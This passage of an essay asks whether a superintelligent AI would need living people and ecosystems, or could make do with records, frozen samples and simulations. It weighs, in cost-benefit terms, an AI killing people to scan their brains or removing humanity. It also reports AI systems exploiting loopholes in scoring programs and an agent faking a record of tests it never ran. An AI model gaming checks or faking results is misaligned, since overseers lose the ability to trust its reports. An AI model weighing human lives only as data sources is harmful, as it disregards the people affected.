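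Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that developers have no reason to throw away their old data. They compared adding new data to the old in each round with replacing the old data. For linear regression, a simple statistical method, they proved how the error grows. The table gives this error as a multiple of the error of a model trained only on the real data.

| Round | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
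|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | at most 1.63 |

When the old data are kept, the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the total. Its mistakes therefore shift the result by a hundredth as much as they would if the batch replaced the old data, and add only a ten-thousandth as much to the squared error. Adding up the batches gives a squared error proportional to $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however long the process runs. The error also never falls below the first batch's contribution of 1, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

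Yunzhen Feng and colleagues had models calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and summarise news articles, and found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent model collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites their work as part of the evidence that a verified selection of synthetic data can substantially outperform unverified data, and in some settings even the full set of human-written data.

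Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that even a small proportion of such data can cause it and that recovery is nearly impossible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also proves that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent of the real data changes the outcome. Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in the research. Some researchers use the term whenever synthetic data do any harm, and others only when the harm keeps growing.

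None of these results requires a continuing supply of data from living people. The remedy is real data, which an AI could store, although stored data would not show how the world has changed since it was collected.

### Search without an end point

A model that doesn't collapse might still run out of ideas. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined the alternative, an open-ended system, as one whose products are both novel and learnable to a given observer. Suppose the observer has seen the first $t$ products and predicts product $T$ with average error $\ell(t,T)$. The products are novel if, for every $T$, some later product $T'$ is harder to predict, so that $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products reduces the error.

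A clock is not open-ended because it never produces anything novel, and static is not open-ended because studying it doesn't help an observer predict what comes next. A language model that has finished training eventually stops being open-ended too, because a patient enough observer would learn the whole range of its output. AlphaGo Zero was open-ended to human Go players while it was training, but only in Go. Since open-endedness depends on the observer, humanity could be open-ended to us but not to a superintelligence.

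Researchers have tried for decades to produce open-ended evolution inside computers. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself around a computer's memory with occasional errors. Some of its descendants soon became parasites, shorter programs that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code. Other programs evolved resistance, and some evolved ways to exploit the parasites. Ray had designed none of this, but new developments became rarer over time, and a later version that spread across a network of computers never produced the rapid growth in complexity he had hoped for.

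In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues gave self-copying programs extra computing time for performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when they were not. The operation evolved by many different routes, but the researchers had chosen which operations to reward.

Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for more than three billion years without such a list, and nobody knows exactly what computer simulations of evolution lack. That is a reason to think ecosystems can do something artificial search cannot yet do. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence could run evolution in a far larger and richer artificial world and wouldn't have to depend on random mutation.

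Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) already finds new ideas without outside sources. A language model rewrites a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the system keeps a varied collection of good programs to rewrite further. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

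The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It was very good at finding loopholes in their scoring programs, such as too much tolerance for rounding errors, and they had to rewrite the scoring to close them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, uses similar methods to improve the code of AI agents. One of its agents produced a fake record of tests it had never run. A stronger search is more likely to find flaws in the verifier, and in these cases people noticed the problem and fixed it. A superintelligence would need some other way to catch its own shortcuts, though it would also have more reason to care about real results than a program that only maximizes a score.

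### Mathematics by machine

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs but credited the arguments to AI.

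On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The model's success rate therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

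It isn't clear how much people contributed. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several other mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If they are right, the model did more than OpenAI has described, proposing problems as well as solving them.

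OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

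Even a Lean proof needs further checking, because Lean confirms only that it proves the statement as written in code. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper.

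Lean also doesn't check whether a result is important. In October OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof that the mathematics behind part of particle physics is sound. After the proof's release in November, the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* complained that experts had mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in words, and that the material contained few of the new ideas the subject needs.

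The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with the AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. The mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

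The proof still relies heavily on human work. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, the mathematician Ana Caraiani calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people created.

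Caraiani's point is better evidence for the value of past mathematicians' work than for keeping living mathematicians. Stepanov's method is in print, so an AI could use it even if nobody were alive to explain it. Alpöge's idea is better evidence for keeping people, since he supplied it during the work, but nobody has tested whether Claude would have found it alone with more time. The origin of the Navier–Stokes solution is also in dispute. Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI denies this.

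Language models tend to give similar answers to open questions, but this matters less when a verifier lets an AI make thousands of attempts and discard all but the best. If the October results mostly hold up, they will show that a model trained on human mathematics can produce a lot of new mathematics with little further help. They can't show whether a model could have got that far without any human mathematics. AlphaGo Zero is the better evidence on that question so far, although Go is much simpler than mathematics.

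### Where only the world can check

How much an AI needs other people's ideas depends largely on how easily it can check ideas itself. In mathematics, programming and games with fixed rules, it can check them by computation alone. People may keep contributing for a while, as Alpöge did, but each improvement in the AI's search leaves fewer ideas for them to find first. A superintelligence would therefore have little reason to preserve eight billion people for the theorems they could prove.

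In chemistry and engineering, the AI has to test many of its ideas on real materials, but robots can run the tests. In 2023 a team in Berkeley described A-Lab, where an AI system chose recipes for new materials, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. The team reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the data and argued in 2024 that none of them was new, mainly because the software had misread the measurements. A superintelligence would presumably interpret the results better, and it would need only powders, furnaces and instruments, so it could do this work on Mars.

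Some ideas, such as a joke or a treatment for depression, can be tested only on people. An AI that wanted to make people laugh or recover would need them for these tests, but that goal would already give it a reason to keep them. An AI that had got rid of humanity would have no use for the treatment.

The remaining facts are about the living sources themselves, such as which molecules frogs actually make or what people would have written in the next century. Experiments on powders can't reveal these facts, so an AI needs the frogs and the people unless it has already measured them or can predict what they will do.

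## Keeping records of species and brains instead of the originals

How well a record can replace a frog depends on how much of the frog is distinct information rather than repetition. Nearly all DNA duplicates information found in other DNA. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the total at about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, with an uncertainty of about two thirds either way. This DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes.

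They count every base pair as separate information, even when two organisms are clones, because each organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way. That makes sense for measuring a working biosphere, but an AI that only wants to know an oak tree's DNA sequence needs to read it once, because every cell of the tree carries almost the same genome.

In 2011 Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated that there are about 8.7 million species of eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. A base pair is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to store. If each species has a genome of a billion base pairs, one genome per species takes

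$$8.7 \times 10^6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{16} \text{ bits},$$

or about 2.2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The biosphere contains roughly 6 × 10²¹ times as many base pairs as this library would.

A billion base pairs is a rough guess at the average genome length. Landenmark and colleagues used averages of 4.5 billion for animals, 6 billion for plants and 32 million for fungi. Even if every species had a genome as long as the average plant's, the library would take only 13 petabytes. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored computer files in synthetic DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the 2.2-petabyte version would weigh about a hundredth of a gram.

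### What one genome per species leaves out

Storing one genome per species omits the differences between individuals. A typical person's genome differs from the standard human reference at 4 to 5 million places. Each difference takes about five bytes to store, so one person's differences take about 25 megabytes and those of everyone alive take about 200 petabytes. That is nearly a hundred times larger than the species library, although shared ancestry would allow a lot of compression.

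The library also leaves out bacteria and other microbes without a nucleus. Their genomes average only 3.2 million base pairs, but biologists disagree widely about how many species there are. In 2016, Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon estimated that there are up to a trillion microbial species, whose genomes would take up about 800 petabytes. In 2019, Stilianos Louca and colleagues estimated about a million, whose genomes would take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive.

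Even on the high estimates, storage is therefore a less serious difficulty than the fact that a genome doesn't contain everything an organism passes on. An embryo develops inside an egg, seed or womb that already has working parts, and many animals learn from one another. In 2018 Brett Jesmer and colleagues reported that fewer than one in ten bighorn sheep migrated after conservationists had moved them to unfamiliar land, whereas most sheep in long-established herds did. Newly founded herds needed decades to learn the routes. These routes aren't in the sheep's genomes, but a few GPS collars could record them.

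Relations between species, such as which insect pollinates a flower, also need separate records. Gane Ka-Shu Wong argues in *Earth BioGenome Project* that biologists must record variation within species and the traits of living organisms, in addition to sequencing one genome per species.

### How much is on record so far

The Earth BioGenome Project is an international effort to sequence every known eukaryote. Its *EBP Dashboard* counts 6,619 public genomes that meet the project's standards, about 0.4 per cent of the 1.67 million known species. Affiliated projects produced over half of these genomes. The project's *Creating a new foundation for biology* says that the first phase is approaching 10,000 genomes, which doesn't fit the dashboard's figure well unless it includes unpublished genomes.

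The project aims to produce 3,000 new genomes a month and finish sequencing all known species by 2035, according to EMBL, a European research laboratory that takes part. At that rate, the work would take about 46 years, so the project would have to speed up again to meet that date. Its present pace is much slower. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Production Genomics* reports that the institute produces one genome every six hours and has produced 46 per cent of the world's total. If the institute still produces that share, the world is adding about 3,200 genomes a year, and sequencing the known species would take another five centuries.

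A superintelligence could build more sequencing machines, but it would also have to find the organisms. The project estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of species are still unknown to science. The University of Kansas' *KU team plans US network for high-quality reference genome sequencing* says that reference genomes typically require fresh samples, and that researchers have only 100 to 200 reference genomes for the more than 21,000 known species of bee. An AI that cleared a forest now without surveying it first would destroy the only copies of most of what lives there.

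### What AI systems learn from the records

AI systems can already learn a lot from stored DNA sequences. Evo 2, a DNA language model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters from more than 100,000 genomes. This data would fit in about 2.3 terabytes. The model can often tell which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful, without having been trained on labelled mutations. It can also write new sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome, but a sequence that resembles a genome may not be able to run a cell.

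A later experiment by Samuel King and colleagues, in 2025, tested whether designed genomes work. They used the Evo models, further trained on related viruses, to design versions of a virus that infects bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tried, 16 produced working viruses. Another model, ESM3, trained on billions of protein sequences, designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one.

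Evo 2 is also a test of what a model can learn about organisms missing from its data. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes to make misuse harder. The model then did badly at predicting those viruses' sequences and the effects of mutations in their proteins. Training on trillions of DNA letters from other organisms did not make up for the missing viruses, as one would expect if many of a virus's details are contingent facts.

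A new protein sequence helps a model less when the model already has many related ones. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, compares a protein with related sequences from other species. Its developers found that accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond about 100. Sequences from a newly discovered beetle could therefore help a great deal with a protein that has few known relatives, but hardly at all with one that has many.

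Xingyi Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on the usual protein database gave diminishing returns or overfitted, memorising their examples instead of learning general patterns. The team avoided both problems by adding sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater.

Companies are betting that more wild DNA will keep improving their models. Basecamp Research (2026) says that its EDEN models became more capable as their training data grew larger and more varied. It trained them on its own database, which includes 10 billion newly found genes from a million newly found species. The company wants to use the models to design medicines, so it has an interest in making the data sound valuable, but its claim agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found. According to Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes the sequencing machines, Basecamp plans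 to collect DNA from over 100 million more species. That is far more than the estimated number of eukaryotic species, so most of them must be microbes. PacBio (2026), another supplier, expects the work to need about 100,000 samples.

Taking a soil sample leaves the ecosystem intact but doesn't require anyone to preserve it afterwards. An AI would need the ecosystem again only if the microbes changed or the first sample missed something.

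Sequences alone also reveal little about how a cell responds to a drug. In October 2026 Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly \$2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced \$1.8 billion for biological data, computing and new measuring technology. The aim is to train AI to predict what cells do. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are contributing \$300 million between them. If existing records were enough, these companies would have little reason to pay for new measurements. But the measurements require cells in a laboratory, which demands much less than keeping the living world.

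### Using a sequence without the organism

Once a sequence is online, people can benefit from it without handling the organism. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine without a sample of the virus. The company still needed living cells, animals and volunteers to find out whether the vaccine worked.

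Governments have been arguing for ten years about who should benefit from such data. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty in force since 1993, countries are supposed to share in the benefits from their genetic resources. A later agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, requires permission to collect physical samples. Neither clearly covers "digital sequence information", the treaty's term for genetic data in databases. A company can download a frog's gene sequence without asking the country the frog came from. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that only 16 per cent of the sequences in the main public databases name a country of origin.

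In 2024 the treaty's members agreed on a remedy, the Cali Fund. Large companies in industries that use genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, are supposed to pay it 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, but the payments are voluntary. Half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, in return for protecting biodiversity. The fund's designers mentioned a possible \$1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received \$10,588, from five small companies. At a summit in Armenia in October 2026, countries kept the suggested rates but postponed other decisions about the fund until 2028.

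Drug companies may value wild species even though the fund is nearly empty. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, the policy researcher Juliette Landry says a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A pharmaceutical trade group also disputes the fund's assumptions about how companies use the data to discover medicines.

But a company that has downloaded a frog's gene would still have it if the frog died out. Anyone who wanted more of the substance used to have to go back to the frog, and the treaty's members are trying to restore that link by agreement. An AI with no rivals couldn't blame competitors for its own failure to pay, but like the company, it would still have anything it had already recorded if the original disappeared.

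### How much storage a person needs

Brains require much more storage than genomes. In April 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The images take up about 1.6 petabytes, almost as much as one genome from every species on Earth would.

A human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of that sample, so images of the whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 2 million petabytes. Five electron microscopes needed nearly six months to photograph the mouse tissue. At that speed they would need about 600,000 years to photograph one human brain, though an AI could build more microscopes.

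The images contain far more than the wiring. Suppose a brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat tissue that a connection's size, which reflects its strength, carries about 5 bits. A list of all the connections grouped by the neuron they come from would therefore take

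$$10^{14} \times 42 \text{ bits} \approx 0.5 \text{ petabytes}.$$

An AI interested only in what people know could store much less. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that a person retains about a billion bits (125 megabytes) over a lifetime. His estimate leaves out many skills, such as riding a bicycle, so the total for everything a person has learnt is probably higher.

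| Record | One person | Everyone alive, in petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, as differences from a reference | 25 megabytes | 200 |
| Memories, on Landauer's estimate | 125 megabytes | 1,000 |
| Wiring map | 0.5 petabytes | 4 billion |
| Brain images | 2 million petabytes | 15 million billion |

Wiring maps of everyone's brains would fit into about 20 tonnes of DNA at the density Erlich and Zielinski reached. Storing the images would take over 70 million tonnes, so an AI would presumably extract the wiring and discard most of the images.

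### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map leaves out some of what determines how a brain behaves. Neurons with similar shapes can respond differently because they have different proteins in their membranes. Hormones and other chemicals change how whole circuits work, and a map made from electron microscope images shows few of these chemicals.

In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring map of the 302 neurons in a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in living worms and measured how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring would predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach others without a direct connection. The MICrONS team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, which provides some of the information that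 a wiring map lacks.

The method also requires a dead brain, because the tissue has to be sliced. The researchers cut the mouse's into nearly 28,000 slices. An AI that wanted a record of everyone's brain wiring could kill people to get it, or wait and scan them after they died naturally. A patient AI would lose little by waiting, and it could question people in the meantime. That would be a reason to let people now alive finish their lives, but it doesn't by itself explain why the AI would want another generation.

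### What nobody thought to measure

The main objection to replacing living sources with records is that a record contains only what its maker measured, by choice or by accident. The history of biology supports this objection. For example, ordinary DNA sequencing used to record the four letters but not the chemical tags that cells attach to them to help control which genes are active. A biologist who had kept only the letters could not recover the tags later by studying the letters harder, because the data processing inequality applies to records as well.

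A superintelligence would measure more than a human biologist, but it couldn't be sure that it had measured everything that would ever matter, so it could keep physical samples as well. People have already used such samples to answer questions that the collectors never considered. Victorian and later egg collectors wanted attractive shells. In 1967 Derek Ratcliffe weighed and measured shells from their collections and found that those of British peregrine falcons had become much thinner since the late 1940s. The pesticide DDT turned out to be responsible. Ratcliffe could not have discovered the thinning from a catalogue of the eggs' colours.

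Frozen cells can preserve more. In 1988, eight years before anyone cloned a mammal from an adult cell, conservationists froze cells from a black-footed ferret called Willa. A clone of Willa was born in December 2020. Her cells also contained genetic variation that the living ferrets, all descended from seven other animals, had lost. Species lose variation and people forget, so an old sample may contain information that no survivor still has.

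Seeds keep well with little attention. The seed vault on the Arctic island of Svalbard holds more than a million samples of crop varieties in one cold tunnel. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the vault and grew new plants.

Some species are hard to store or revive from samples, though. Ordinary seed banks can't store the seeds of many tropical trees, which die when they dry out. The ferret clone needed a domestic ferret as a surrogate mother, so an AI that kept no living ferrets would need to build an artificial womb or find another animal. An attempt to clone the extinct Pyrenean ibex in 2003 produced a kid that died within minutes because of a lung defect. A superintelligence would probably solve these problems, but a sheep grown from frozen cells would still not know where to migrate, and a child grown from a frozen embryo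 would not know its parents' language unless somebody or something taught it from recordings.

Brains are a harder case, because most of what makes a person informative is learnt. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a way to fix brain tissue with chemicals and then cool it to about −135 °C without ice damage. The method preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains well enough for electron microscopes to trace the connections. It kills the animal, and nobody knows how to revive one. But a preserved brain keeps many molecules that a wiring map omits, so an AI could examine it again later with better instruments. All eight billion human brains would fit into a cube about 210 metres wide.

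The objection therefore has to be about what records and samples together leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a living source supplies information worth 100 to an AI and takes resources worth 30 to keep. A digital record captures 80 of that value and uses resources worth 1, while a record with frozen samples captures 95 and uses 2. Adding the samples gains 15 for 1 more in resources, so they are well worth keeping. Replacing the record and samples with the living source gains only 5 more for an extra 28 in resources.

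With these numbers, keeping the living source is better for the AI only if the record and samples together capture less than 72, or if keeping the source means giving up less than 7. The first threshold is lower than the 91 per cent in the forest example because the land is worth more to this AI. Nobody can say what share a real collection would capture, since that depends on questions nobody has asked yet. It would capture nearly all the information in the genes of a known beetle, but the share could be far lower for a forest full of undiscovered species or a culture that has written little down, at least until the AI has studied them for longer.

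A frozen seed doesn't evolve, and a preserved brain has no new thoughts. To learn what the originals would have done next, the AI would have to predict their behaviour or revive some of them.

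## Simulating people and ecosystems

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent robots would spread through space and turn whatever they occupied into computers, because competition would reward the robots that made the most use of every atom. He didn't expect people to do well in this world, because a copied human mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and these might take up a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself. To compete, the mind would have to replace its slow parts one by one until it was no longer human.

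Moravec thought the people of the past might return, because a powerful enough machine could remember a person in such detail that the person would live again in its thoughts. If such machines spent even a tiny fraction of their effort on the human past, they would replay our entire history many times, with variations.

Moravec doesn't explain where a machine would get the details for its replays of the past. If no trace remains of what a medieval farmer said one morning, the data processing inequality implies that no machine, however powerful, could work it out. The machine would have to make something up. Moravec accepts that some replays would be accurate and others artistically enhanced, but an AI can't learn what happened from details it invented.

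### The power needed to simulate everyone

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, judges that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. At that rate, matching the brains of 8.2 billion people would take 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations a second.

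A brain runs on about 20 watts. Equally efficient hardware would need 164 gigawatts to simulate everyone, about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Recent AI chips need roughly a kilowatt, including cooling, for 10¹⁵ operations a second, so simulating everyone on them at that rate per person would take 8.2 terawatts, or about one part in 20,000 of the sunlight. The next table gives the same figure for the rest of Carlsmith's range.

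| Operations a second per brain | Power for everyone on recent chips, compared with the sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 part in 2 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 20,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 200 |
| 10²¹ | 47 times as much |

Carlsmith finds the first three rows plausible and puts the chance that a brain needs more than the figure in the last row at less than 10 per cent. Even the power in the last row is about one part in 46 million of the Sun's total output, nearly all of which misses the Earth.

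These figures are for matching what brains can do, and imitating one particular person could take more. They apply only if the right software exists and the computers have enough memory and can move data fast enough. They don't cover bodies or the things people interact with.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, makes a similar estimate for all of human history. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, although the product is more than ten times larger. The error makes little difference, because he also estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. That computer could simulate every human thought so far in at most 15 millionths of a second. The much smaller machine that runs everyone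 alive at normal speed would take about 600 years.

Bostrom suggests that such simulations might have negligible scientific value for a civilisation far more intelligent than ours. If he is right, this also weakens Musk's argument, because an AI with nothing to learn from an accurate simulation of human life might have little to learn from human life itself.

### Insects and soil

Bostrom's estimate is low partly because he assumes the surroundings are simulated only in enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. He leaves out the inside of the Earth and has the computer make up microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. That might fool a simulated biologist, but the AI would learn no biology from it, because it would have invented whatever the biologist saw.

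An AI that wanted to learn from ecosystems would have to simulate far more. There may be 10¹⁹ insects alive, and a small insect has around 100,000 neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of neurons, simulating all the insects would take about 1,400 times as much as simulating all the people. On recent chips, simulating the insects would use as much power as about a fifteenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

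Microbes are much harder to simulate efficiently. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a model of a bacterium with 525 genes. The model correctly predicted whether the cell could live without a given gene in about 79 per cent of cases. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has since simulated a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes in three dimensions, through the 105 minutes it takes to grow and divide. Each run took several days on two graphics chips, so simulating one cell in real time would take more than a hundred chips and tens of kilowatts, whereas a real bacterium uses about a trillionth of a watt. Simulating all of the world's roughly 10³⁰ microbes this way would take roughly a hundred million times the Sun's output.

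Better methods would reduce that enormously, and an AI probably wouldn't simulate every microbe at once. It could use a coarser model, as ecologists do. The Madingley model, which Mike Harfoot and colleagues published in 2014, covers animals all over the world, from creatures weighing ten millionths of a gram to whales. It groups animals by size, diet and a few other traits instead of by species, so it can estimate how many large plant-eaters a region supports, but not which frogs have unusual molecules in their skin. The less computation a simulation uses, the more contingent facts it omits, and at the level of cells, observing the living ecosystem takes far fewer resources than simulating it.

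### Possible futures and the actual one

Even a very detailed simulation might not predict what its original will do. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an AI's measurements are wrong by $\delta$ at the start, errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

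Suppose errors double every ten days. An AI that measured everything to within a thousandth of the largest error it could tolerate would have a useful forecast for about 100 days. Measuring a million times more precisely would add only another 200 days.

Real ecosystems can be unpredictable. In 2008 Elisa Benincà and colleagues analysed a plankton community from the Baltic Sea that had lived in a laboratory tank for more than six years. Its numbers kept rising and falling under constant conditions, and forecasts worked for only 15 to 30 days ahead. Human history is probably unpredictable too. Tiny differences in timing determine which sperm fertilises an egg, so a simulated world that differed even slightly from the real one would soon contain different children.

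A simulation of a chaotic system can still show one way things might have gone, and the AI can run it again to see another. Whether this is good enough depends on what the AI wants to know. For estimating how often democracies become dictatorships, a thousand simulated centuries are much more useful than one real century. They may also be better for finding rare ideas. An invention that people would make in one out of a thousand possible centuries has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in the real one, but a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand simulations.

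A sample can give the AI only probabilities for who will win an election in 2060. To learn the actual result, it must let the election happen, but that result matters only to an AI that cares about particular events as well as general laws. Even that AI would need living people only if it wanted history to continue, because if it got rid of humanity in 2050, there would be no 2060 election to learn about.

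### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with less work than going through the steps. His best-known example is rule 30, the cellular automaton whose results language models could not learn to predict. Some other rules have shortcuts. For rule 90, which turns a cell on if exactly one of its neighbours was on, a formula gives any cell's state after a million steps without computing the steps in between. Wolfram thinks rule 30 has no such formula, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

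If human lives are computationally irreducible, an AI cannot use a formula to predict how they will turn out. To find out, it must either let people live or run a simulation with as many steps as the lives themselves. Such a simulation raises moral questions of its own if simulated people can suffer.

But irreducibility doesn't limit where the steps happen or how fast. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times. On Carlsmith's central estimate, running everyone a thousand times faster than life would take about 5 per cent of the sunlight, and a simulated century would take five weeks. The energy needed for each simulated year would stay the same. An AI that wanted the information sooner might therefore prefer the simulation to the original, which can't be sped up.

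Many questions about irreducible processes have easy answers. Nobody can work out where each molecule in a tyre will be in an hour without following all the collisions, but the pressure follows from a simple law. If an AI cares only about averages, it may not need to simulate most of the steps.

### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue in a 2021 paper, "The World Is Not a Theorem", that nobody can list in advance what a biosphere might do. They start from the premise that an object has no fixed set of uses. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or spear fish when tied to a pole. No procedure can list all its uses, and nobody can deduce the rest from knowing some of them.

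Old parts repeatedly gain new uses as life evolves. The swim bladder, which keeps a fish at the right depth, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it existed, a worm or bacterium could also live in it, although natural selection had not shaped it for that. Kauffman and Roli conclude that nobody can list the possibilities beforehand, so nobody can write equations for how life will evolve or assign probabilities to what it will do. If they are right, an AI cannot sample possible futures, because it cannot specify what the possibilities are.

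In 1995, by contrast, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a library containing every possible genome, each written as a string of the four DNA letters. The library is enormous, but each book is one definite string, and evolution moves from book to book. Kauffman and Roli can reply that a list of genomes doesn't include what the organisms will do with their parts.

A stronger objection is that programmers don't have to list an object's uses to simulate them. If a simulation represents a screwdriver's shape and stiffness accurately enough, somebody in it can use the screwdriver to open a paint tin, even if the programmer never thought of that use. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that he rewarded for moving fast. Some evolved tall bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly without walking, although Sims had not specified falling as a way to travel.

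Kauffman and Roli's argument does count against simplified simulations. A model of early feathers that recorded only how well they kept dinosaurs warm could not show feathers later being used for flight. An AI would need to include every property that might turn out to matter, and it can't know which those are. That pushes it towards simulating in fine detail, where using the living original instead would save the most resources.

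### How well current models imitate people

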